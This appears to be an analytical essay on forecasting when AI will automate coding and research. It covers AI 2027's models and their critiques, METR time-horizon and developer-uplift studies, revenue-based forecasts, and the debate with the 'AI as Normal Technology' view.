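On this curve the time horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start, in December 2028, regardless of the starting horizon or how demanding the milestone is. One reader replaced the 15-minute starting horizon with 15 nanoseconds and still got mid-2026 as the most likely date. titotal also fitted a gentler curve that matched METR's data about as well but gave a horizon of only a few months in 2030.

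The authors replied that some acceleration is plausible on general grounds. If AI will eventually outdo people at tasks of any length, the trend must at some point rise faster than an exponential, and going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. This is a reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it gives little support for acceleration starting at 15-minute tasks. In the May revision, Lifland lowered the probability of an early start.

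The choice of curve matters much more for the time-horizon-extension method than for the benchmarks-and-gaps method. Extending the time horizon from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten years takes 73 months at a constant doubling time and 37 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, before any research speed-up. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, the horizon has to double only about five times, which takes 15 months with a constant doubling time and about 12 with the shrinking one.

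titotal's objection to the RE-Bench step was that the fitted curve played no part in the simulation, which used the forecasters' own intervals. The curve was weak evidence anyway, because record scores had not yet shown where they would level off. When titotal let the data choose the ceiling, it came out at about 0.5, as if progress were nearly over. The authors answered that a ceiling of 0.5 makes no sense when METR's own solutions score 1.0. They agreed, though, that the write-up should have explained the adjustment, and that the model might be better off without RE-Bench. They had designed that step before METR published its time-horizon trend.

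He also applied the research speed-up formula to past years. It implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic thought that AI help had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%. According to titotal, Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps median would have been about four years later without the speed-up.

### Whether anyone can forecast an unmeasured gap

Even if every curve were right, using the speed of benchmark progress to estimate how long the gaps will take to close would give dates that are too early. An ability ends up on a list of gaps because nobody has a good way to score it, and abilities without a score tend to improve more slowly.

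Lifland's estimate for engineering complexity shows the problem, because all of its evidence came from the measured trend. He treated the move to much larger programs as two more doublings of a quantity that grows along with METR's time horizon. At three months per doubling, the move would take six months, but he cut this to three because the tasks wouldn't be getting harder in any other way at the same time.

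Lists of gaps also tend to grow. People once expected that an AI would need most of human intelligence to play chess at the highest level, and the missing abilities became much easier to see once chess programs reached that level. Lifland agreed that this history should worry forecasters, but he thought the comparison was imperfect because it was usually clear that solving earlier benchmarks would leave AI nowhere near a superhuman coder, whereas RE-Bench tasks resemble the work such a coder would do.

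The model includes an allowance for unlisted gaps, but Lifland's estimate of 5.5 months is only 13% of his total. FutureSearch's figures give some idea of how a larger allowance would change the forecast. Its gaps other than time horizon are about 2.5 times as long as Lifland's, and its median is three years later. Lifland also allowed for things he might have missed by putting his personal median at 2030 in April 2025, two years after the model's 2028, and he later judged that 2030 looked more accurate.

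### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods. It extends METR's time-horizon trend, without a RE-Bench step or a list of gaps, to the level that would allow an Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The milestone is somewhat weaker than the superhuman coder, which also has to be much faster and more numerous than people.

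In the new model, time horizons grow with effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Progress therefore slows if investment slows, and speeds up as AI helps with research. Once coding is automated, the model tracks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

Dropping the gaps puts all the uncertainty about how much benchmarks overstate real-world ability back into one number, the required horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, wrote that he did not know whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or a 100-year horizon would be needed. He would have preferred to extend a trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, but there was too little data.

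With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old time-horizon method predicted January 2027 with an accelerating trend and September 2028 with a steady one, so the new date was about five or three years later, respectively. It was also three years later than the old benchmarks-and-gaps median of December 2028.

Most of the shift came from changes to the model. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year version roughly as follows:

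| Reason | Delay in years |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 |
| Computing power for experiments also limits progress | 1 |
| Revised estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 |

New test results directly explain only about 0.6 years, which is part of the last row. The results showed that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland had assumed.

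The two years in the first row come from two assumptions in the April 2025 model. First, it assumed no diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the speed of software research, progress stayed twice as fast forever, even though researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Second, it assumed that AI would be very useful very early. By the formula for v, an AI halfway to a superhuman coder would already have tripled the speed of algorithmic progress. In the December model, AI helped much less at that stage, and the team traced about half of this difference to a bug in the old code. titotal had already questioned the same part of the model after running it backwards.

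The gap between ability and usefulness therefore affected the AI 2027 forecast twice. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for it when they estimated how far an AI that saturated the benchmarks would be from doing an engineer's job. They allowed for it much less when they estimated how useful such an AI would be to researchers in the meantime, and correcting that second estimate moved the forecast date more than any new benchmark result did.

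Several newspapers overstated how much later the new forecast was. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the newspapers compared the old mode, the single most likely year, with the new median, the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of the event. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median is later than its mode even if nobody has changed their mind. In April 2025 the mode was around 2027, while the authors' medians already ranged from 2028 to 2030.

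According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder soon moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. In August 2026 the team made its forecasts slightly earlier again and added two alternatives to time horizons, one based on coding uplift and the other on AI companies' revenue.

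### Grading the scenario

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared dated numerical predictions from the project's own AI 2027 scenario with actual progress, which it estimated was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

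The overall figure hides large differences between items:

- The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion for the leading company.
- A leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- 80% time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation run that matches the scenario. Against the graph that the authors had originally published, the figure was 0.66, but that graph contained an error. titotal had pointed out that it did not come from the model.

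The average also depends on how the graders group the items. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Weighting all the predictions equally gives an average of 75%, and the median is 84%. The graders preferred to average by category because they think what a given amount of computing power achieves is much less certain than how much there will be. That choice is sensible, but they were grading their own forecast, and a different sensible choice would have added ten points or more.

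By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario's events for early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", matched reality well. Its events for mid-2026 did not, because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The scenario also had the leading company secure against major criminal groups by then, but the graders doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI was.

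Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software, was far behind the other numerical measures of AI progress. The scenario had it reaching 1.9 by the end of 2026. In February the graders' estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning of the scenario. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them explained that the low score came mostly from uplift starting lower than assumed, and much less from slow growth since. He added that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction after the grading.

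Customers were thus paying for AI sooner than AI 2027 forecast, while researchers were getting less help from it than forecast. Slow adoption is unlikely to explain the shortfall in research help, since AI companies are among the quickest to use their own models. More likely explanations are that benchmarks overstate what AI can do, or that research depends on scarce computing power for experiments as much as on fast coding.

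METR's November 2026 measurements suggest that time horizons have fallen behind the scenario since February's grading, though the comparison is loose because METR has changed its tasks since the prediction. A simulation run at the scenario's speed would reach an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The newest models could finish tasks that take a person about one working week. If that is a horizon at 50% reliability, and the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, the 80% horizon is 7 to 10 hours. Reaching 120 hours would take about four doublings, or a little over a year at the current rate.

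## Forecasting from measured usefulness instead of benchmarks

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to time horizons: coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. Both measure usefulness, so forecasters who extrapolate from either have less need to guess how much a benchmark overstates real ability. But both are harder to interpret than a test score, and estimates from the past year of how much AI speeds up its users range from 1.04x to 12x.

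### Why the forecasters wanted other measures

To turn METR's trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were unsure in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* what horizon is needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo's earlier range, from one month to 100 years, spans a factor of about 1,200, or about ten doublings. At four months per doubling, that range alone moves the forecast date by about 41 months. Forecasters also disagree about whether successive doublings get faster, and in the group's December 2025 model this assumption could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

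If AI does a share a of all coding work and that share takes engineers no time, they still have to do the remaining 1 − a, so their uplift is 1/(1 − a). The uplift is 2x if AI does half the work and 20x if it does 95%. A company that would rather lose its engineers than its AI must have an uplift near 20x.

Kokotajlo's median for the uplift at that point is 20x. The full AI Futures Model implies 32x, but the group thinks that is a little high because the model leaves out the possibility of giving AI some coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. Raising the required uplift from 10x to 100x would delay the date by only about 17 months at the pace Kokotajlo expects.

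### From an uplift to a date

The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means no help, so subtracting 1 leaves the extra speed that AI provides. In the simplified case above, uplift minus 1 equals a/(1 − a), the ratio of the AI's share of the work to the people's share. As uplift minus 1 repeatedly doubles, the uplift rises from 2x to 3x, 5x, 9x and 17x, while the AI's share rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The extra speed can therefore keep doubling while the AI's share stays below 100%.

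If U0 is today's uplift, U* is the uplift an Automated Coder needs, and uplift minus 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

T = d · log2((U* − 1)/(U0 − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2x, a target of 20x and a doubling time of five months for the extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19) = 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, an Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table keeps his target and doubling time but changes the present uplift.

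| Present uplift | Doublings needed | Wait in months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

The forecasts in the top and bottom rows are more than two and a half years apart, and only the estimate of how useful AI is today differs between them. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast is about as sensitive to that estimate. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimated that if Anthropic's staff really worked four times as fast, his median time until an Automated Coder would drop from four years to about 1.3.

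With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the wait is 15 months if the doubling time is 3.5 months and 34 months if it is eight months. The full model allows for some acceleration near the end, when AI is close to matching people on the last coding tasks they do better.

### METR's developer experiments

The 1.04x and 1.2x figures come from an experiment that METR began in August 2025 as a successor to its trial of early-2025 tools. In both studies, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, and the developers recorded how long it took. The first trial found a 19% slowdown, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, which is an uplift of about 0.84x. The formula can't use that value because uplift minus 1 is negative.

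The second experiment had 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2x, while the 47 newcomers needed 4% less, an uplift of 1.04x. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

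METR thinks these figures are probably too low, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made recruiting harder. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

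Leaving out even one task in ten can hide much of the uplift from AI. Suppose a developer has nine ten-hour tasks on which AI gives an uplift of 1.04x, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the work from 110 hours to about 89, an uplift of 1.24x. If the developer leaves out the long task, METR measures 1.04x, and at Kokotajlo's pace the forecast date moves 13 months later.

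Recorded times were also unreliable. Developers often did something unrelated while an agent worked, or ran several agents at once, and then struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

The experiment tested tools from late 2025, but the forecast starts in August 2026. If the 1.04x figure is right, the 44 months should start from the measurement, which puts the Automated Coder in about mid-2029 instead of April 2030.

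A fixed task avoids the problem of developers withholding work, and METR listed this design among its possible replacements. METR used it in the November 2026 pilot that measured the 1.8x speed-up from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. If Opus 4.6 had given a 1.2x speed-up over working without AI, Fable 5 would have given about 2.2x. But the pilot's task, making a training script run faster, is easy to check, and AI tends to do best on that kind of work.

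Analyzing records of how people already use AI is cheaper than running experiments. METR (2026) studied 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Comparing the estimates with the time people actually spent gave time savings of roughly 1.5x to 13x. Those figures cover only the tasks that staff chose to give to an agent. If an agent makes half of someone's work ten times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, the overall speedup is only 1.8x.

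### What staff at AI companies report

Kokotajlo's choice of 2x lies between the result of METR's experiment and the much higher figure from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. In September 2025, staff who were heavy users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reported a median uplift of 1.25x. By April 2026, the average answer for a new model, Mythos Preview, was 4x, using a geometric mean to limit the influence of a few huge answers. Uplift minus 1 had risen from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months.

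Kokotajlo lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date. He then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

He argued that exaggeration by staff needn't distort the growth rate as long as it stays constant. If people always report three times the extra speed they get, the doubling time comes out right and the date moves by only about eight months. That is fair, but the two surveys covered different models, and one result was a median and the other a geometric mean. According to an online discussion quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, an Anthropic survey of heavy users had a median of 2x and a mean above 3x. Starting the formula at 3x instead of 2x moves the date five months earlier, so the kind of average matters almost as much as a modest bias.

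There are also reasons to think that exaggeration has grown. Staff used emoji in informal Slack polls to report how much the newest model sped up their work, and the reported speed-up reached 12x in October 2026. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that when answering, people think of bursts of work in which AI helped enormously. He wrote a review in eight hours that would otherwise have taken him a working week, a 5x speed-up, but he didn't do all his work five times as fast. He also doubts that people who report 12x would say they were 1,100% more productive.

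Tadepalli tested such answers by asking what else they would imply. Under the model he used, a company whose researchers were all seven times as fast would rather fire 98% of them than give up its AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, and the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, rather than go back from the newest models to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3x over working with GPT-5.2, not over working without AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.2x as fast, their total speed-up would be nearly 1.6x.

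That is close to Greenblatt's own guesses for Anthropic in the Mythos period, which were 1.55x for staff overall and 1.75x for research engineering. Starting from 1.75x, the formula gives a wait of 23 months, only two months longer than Kokotajlo's. So at least the forecast's starting point doesn't depend on trusting the staff surveys.

Counting the code that engineers produce is another way to avoid relying on their impressions. Anthropic's staff were merging about eight times as much code as before, and in July 2026 METR (2026) used a standard economic formula to turn this into an uplift for researchers:

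U = M^β

Here M is the increase in code and β is the share of their time that researchers spend coding. If β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8x. The formula assumes that AI speeds up only coding, which makes the estimate cautious. But it also assumes that extra code can partly substitute for thinking, planning and running experiments. If every result instead needs code and other work in fixed proportions, making half the job eight times as fast gives only 1.8x.

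More code also doesn't mean proportionally more useful software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool increased coding productivity, but the gains only partly carried over to the firms' software output. With agents, code review became a bottleneck, as reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. METR (2026) similarly separates speed from value in its May survey of AI users, because someone can finish a task much faster with AI and still gain little if nobody much needed the task done.

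### Revenue

The revenue method is simpler, and it uses a figure that companies already record. The AI Futures Project models the leading developer's annualised revenue as an exponential function of the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters guess the leading company's revenue when it develops an Automated Coder, and the model gives the date when the index will reach the level that corresponds to that revenue.

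If the index keeps rising by about 15 points a year, it would imply that revenue keeps growing tenfold each year. Anthropic's revenue did grow that fast for several years. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that it tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised rate of 81 times. Todd thought this unlikely to last, because there isn't enough computing power to serve so many new customers and the company can raise prices only so far. The AI Futures Project assumes slower growth of five to seven times a year.

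The effect of that assumption depends on how much revenue still has to grow. If the leading company's revenue had to grow 20-fold, that would take 16 months at tenfold annual growth, 22 months at fivefold (about 50% a quarter) and 33 months at threefold.

Revenue depends on capability, but also on adoption, prices, profit margins and the share of computing power that a company spends on serving customers instead of on research. Todd suggested that Anthropic's growth might fall to OpenAI's rate once Anthropic has no more market share to take. Winning customers from a rival increases the leading company's revenue without making any AI more capable, so it would make the forecast too early. If hospitals and banks take years to buy AI tools, revenue will make the Automated Coder milestone look further away than it is, because an Automated Coder only has to work inside the company that builds it.

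The group gives uplift the most weight of the three anchors. Uplift has the clearest target, although time horizons are easier to measure. Revenue is the least direct measure of coding ability.

### The forecasts in 2026

The table shows how the median dates for an Automated Coder changed over three forecasts. Halstead joined in August.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
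| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Benchmark results caused the large change in April. METR's new results led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. Adding uplift and revenue in August changed the medians less.

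The August ranges were still wide. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland pushed his dates later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data. All the August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, without obstacles such as a government slowdown.

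In November the group focused on a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expected this in 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, had put the 50% point around the end of 2028. A company that can replace its researchers can presumably replace its programmers too, so the new forecast implies an Automated Coder by 2027.

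The main reason for the change was an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, which METR published in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The AI Futures Project took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, the group had graded uplift as one of the areas furthest behind the AI 2027 scenario, but it now put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

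Making progress 1.7x as fast requires staff to speed up by much more than 1.7x, because progress also depends on computing power. Greenblatt estimated that staff would have to work 4x as fast to make progress 1.75x as fast. Tadepalli had earlier used the same model and estimated that staff would have to work 7x as fast to make progress 1.6x as fast. If OpenAI's researchers are typical, AI currently speeds up staff by far less than either estimate requires.

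The evidence from Anthropic is hard for outsiders to check because the company redacted most of what METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the treatment of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where benchmarks overstate general ability most.

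Tadepalli's main objection is that Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling computing power for experiments relative to its trend makes progress 1.24x as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks a company with more productive researchers would want to give them more computing power, so AI and computing power probably deserve roughly equal credit for the faster progress.

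### Whether three anchors are three pieces of evidence

In August, Kokotajlo's parameters gave nearly the same date for an Automated Coder whether the forecast was based on time horizons, uplift or revenue. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the dates they would produce, and he treated the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

It is a weaker reason than agreement between independent measurements would be. In the full model, each anchor determines only how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. All three dates depend on the same forecast of how quickly effective compute will grow, so if that forecast is too fast, they will all be too early.

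The inputs also overlap. Kokotajlo lowered the required time horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, a judgment much like estimating how much AI speeds up engineers. At four months per doubling, that change alone moved the time-horizon date about six months earlier. The group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously picked parameters that confirmed their views. They tried to set the parameters before looking at the results, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

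Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August medians were 26 months apart, even though they used the same three methods. Who chose the parameters evidently mattered more than which anchor they used. A more informative test would be to have several outsiders choose the inputs separately, without seeing the resulting dates, and check whether the anchors still agree.

The November findings were an early test of that agreement. Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7x as fast by November. If METR's estimate is right, all three anchors were too slow, even though they agreed.

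The November forecast has the same weakness, because most of its methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. One method extrapolates the uplift that staff report and gives mid-2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, the latest date from any of the simple methods. The group thinks the assumption of steady exponential growth may be too cautious, but that the staff reports may be too optimistic.

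## Why the normal-technology forecast expects slow effects from fast progress

The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones inside an AI company, such as when it could do without its programmers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the rest of society would then take decades to change. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027 appeared. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes "normal technology" as one of two schools of thought about AI.

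"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. The paper accepts that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but it rejects the picture of AI as something like a new species, whose arrival would transform society regardless of what people and institutions did.

### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social effects into four stages. Researchers improve methods, companies turn the methods into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt.

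| Stage | What slows it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and computing power is limited | Most researchers neglected neural networks for decades |
| Products | Failures are costly, and nobody has written down much of what workers know | Epic's sepsis predictor missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals |
| Early adoption | People take time to change their habits | Nearly a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, under 1% of users used them on a given day |
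| Adaptation | Firms, professions and laws have to change | Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics |

The normal-technology forecast relies on both explanations of the gap between scores and usefulness, benchmark overstatement and diffusion lag. The sepsis predictor is an example of benchmark overstatement. Epic, a maker of hospital software, found high accuracy in its own tests, but one of the inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly flagging cases that doctors had already diagnosed. Electrification is an example of diffusion lag. The motors worked, but factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

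Benchmarks measure only the first stage, methods. Narayanan and Kapoor's slow forecast doesn't assume that progress in methods will stall, so an AI system that gets a perfect score on every benchmark wouldn't refute it. They made this point in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, after disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had brought them new supporters. They thought these supporters had misunderstood the argument, and wrote that neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against it.

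"AI as Normal Technology" does accept evidence about how much people use AI. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults said they used generative AI, but this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The survey was done before coding agents became common, so its figures are a poor guide to use in 2026.

### How slow adoption can slow the technology

In the simple version of diffusion lag, AI gains an ability on schedule, but people take time to start using it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption also delays the ability itself, because developers need experience from real use to build reliable products.

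The forecast's main example is the self-driving car. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, improved through a similar loop by playing against itself. It mastered chess in a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Losing a game of chess is harmless, but a crash can kill someone, so developers could expand each round of driving only modestly beyond the one before.

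A made-up example shows why such a loop is slow. Suppose a self-driving car needs a billion miles of experience, its developer starts with a thousand, and each two-year round can safely cover ten times as many miles as the last. Reaching a billion miles takes six more rounds, or 12 years. Software that learned a hundred times more efficiently would need only ten million miles, but that would still take four rounds, or eight years.

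Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar loops in ordinary offices. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, and privacy concerns limit what the organisation will share with an AI company. Developers may therefore have to learn about each industry, and sometimes each firm, separately.

If the normal-technology forecast is right, a forecaster should predict later dates for some abilities even when the benchmarks are accurate and only adoption is slow. The correction should be large for medicine or driving, where mistakes are serious and simulations are poor, and small for programming tasks that a computer can check.

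### The reply that AI would remove the barriers

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote AI 2027, responded in the summer of 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, sign contracts and train staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just type a question into ChatGPT. Alexander cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He argued that people can adopt AI without their employer's help because it is general and because using it is much like asking a junior colleague.

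AI 2027's forecast depends mainly on adoption by the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and are better than anyone at using AI. Alexander argued that if they automated their own research and built a superintelligence, they could use it to overcome the remaining barriers, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

He also answered the driving example by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. He concluded that self-driving cars took two decades because current AI learns inefficiently from data, and saw no reason to think this would last.

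Reaching a teenager's level of driving would take less experience than the first round in the example above, so the learning loop would almost disappear. But the company would still have to show that its cars rarely kill people, and counting such rare accidents takes many miles, however quickly the software learned to drive. Society lets teenagers drive without such proof but may not be as lenient with a company that wants to put a million cars on the road.

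In their September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that Alexander's reply mostly talked past them, and they answered only parts of it. They objected that he treated access to AI as adoption. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Alexander's figure was 76%, and a gap that large is a reason not to rest either case on a single survey.

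These figures weaken Alexander's account of how fast AI was spreading in 2025, but they don't address his claim about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor replied to that claim by arguing that the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. That is true, but a very capable AI could also work on the obstacles directly, by drafting a regulatory filing, running a trial or retraining staff. How much it achieved would depend on how much authority people gave it, and Narayanan and Kapoor want people to withhold that authority.

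The guide's own evidence also shows that some barriers can fall quickly. It reports that a single product decision, having GPT-5 choose the model automatically, dramatically raised the use of "thinking" models, which most ChatGPT users had ignored for nearly a year.

### Software engineering as a test

In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor applied their framework to particular industries. They argue that legal services are so competitive that lawyers on both sides would use AI to do more work, and clients would gain little. Software is a harder test of their view, because AI is unusually good at coding, programmers adopted it quickly, and regulation is light.

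*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (AI as Normal Technology, June 2026) divides software engineering into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product that the team can vouch for. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has greatly reduced the work of execution but has done little to reduce the other two. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases.

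A simple formula shows what those two numbers would imply. If execution makes up a share e of the work and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / (1 − e + e/s)

If s is 8 and S is 1.3, then e is about 0.26, so execution would be roughly a quarter of the work. That share is plausible, since studies from before coding agents found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If AI then made execution instantaneous, S would rise only to 1.36. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect perfect coding agents to change little. The calculation is rough, because agents may write longer code than people do and releases vary in size.

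The forecast depends on e, the share of the work that AI speeds up, staying low. If AI also learned to write specifications and test the results, e might reach 90%, and the work could go at most ten times faster. Narayanan and Kapoor think this won't happen because once a firm can delegate a decision to AI, its competitors can too, so the valuable decisions become higher-level ones, which people make. This is a good argument about firms that compete on the design of their products, but it is weaker for products like payroll systems and hospital databases, where the buyer just wants something that works.

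They also argue that people must stay accountable for what they ship, and compare the future engineer to a crane operator supervising a machine that does the lifting. Human accountability is partly a technical necessity today because agents are unreliable. If agents became reliable, keeping people accountable would be a choice that law and professional norms could enforce.

Employment figures so far support Narayanan and Kapoor on layoffs. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But these figures depend on employers' honesty, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI tends to reduce hiring instead of causing layoffs. They cite Federal Reserve economists who estimate that the number of software engineers in the United States is still growing, but about three percentage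 points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After three years, there would be about 9% fewer jobs than otherwise, which is a large effect for a technology that supposedly leaves most of the job intact.

### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027. The essay is the best record of where the two sides disagree, because each side had to approve the description of its own view.

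The dividing line is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides expected AI before that point to behave like a normal technology, spreading gradually as firms came to trust it. They also agreed that if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal.

AI 2027 predicted that progress would accelerate sharply once AI automated AI research. But Narayanan and Kapoor thought that no company could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because building it would require a feedback loop with the real world.

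Both sides thought that AI could match or beat experts on essentially all the main benchmarks of 2025 by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this would show little about how well AI could do real work, and they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The AI 2027 team agreed that there was an important gap between benchmark scores and real-world usefulness but thought it was smaller. They saw some benchmarks, including RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI was to automating AI research.

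A year later, several of the shared expectations look too cautious.

| Shared expectation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could saturate the main 2025 benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course: by May, METR's older task set was too easy to measure the best models reliably |
| Before strong AGI, AI won't work alone for long periods | Doubtful: Redwood Research's agents did months of easily checked software work with occasional reminders |
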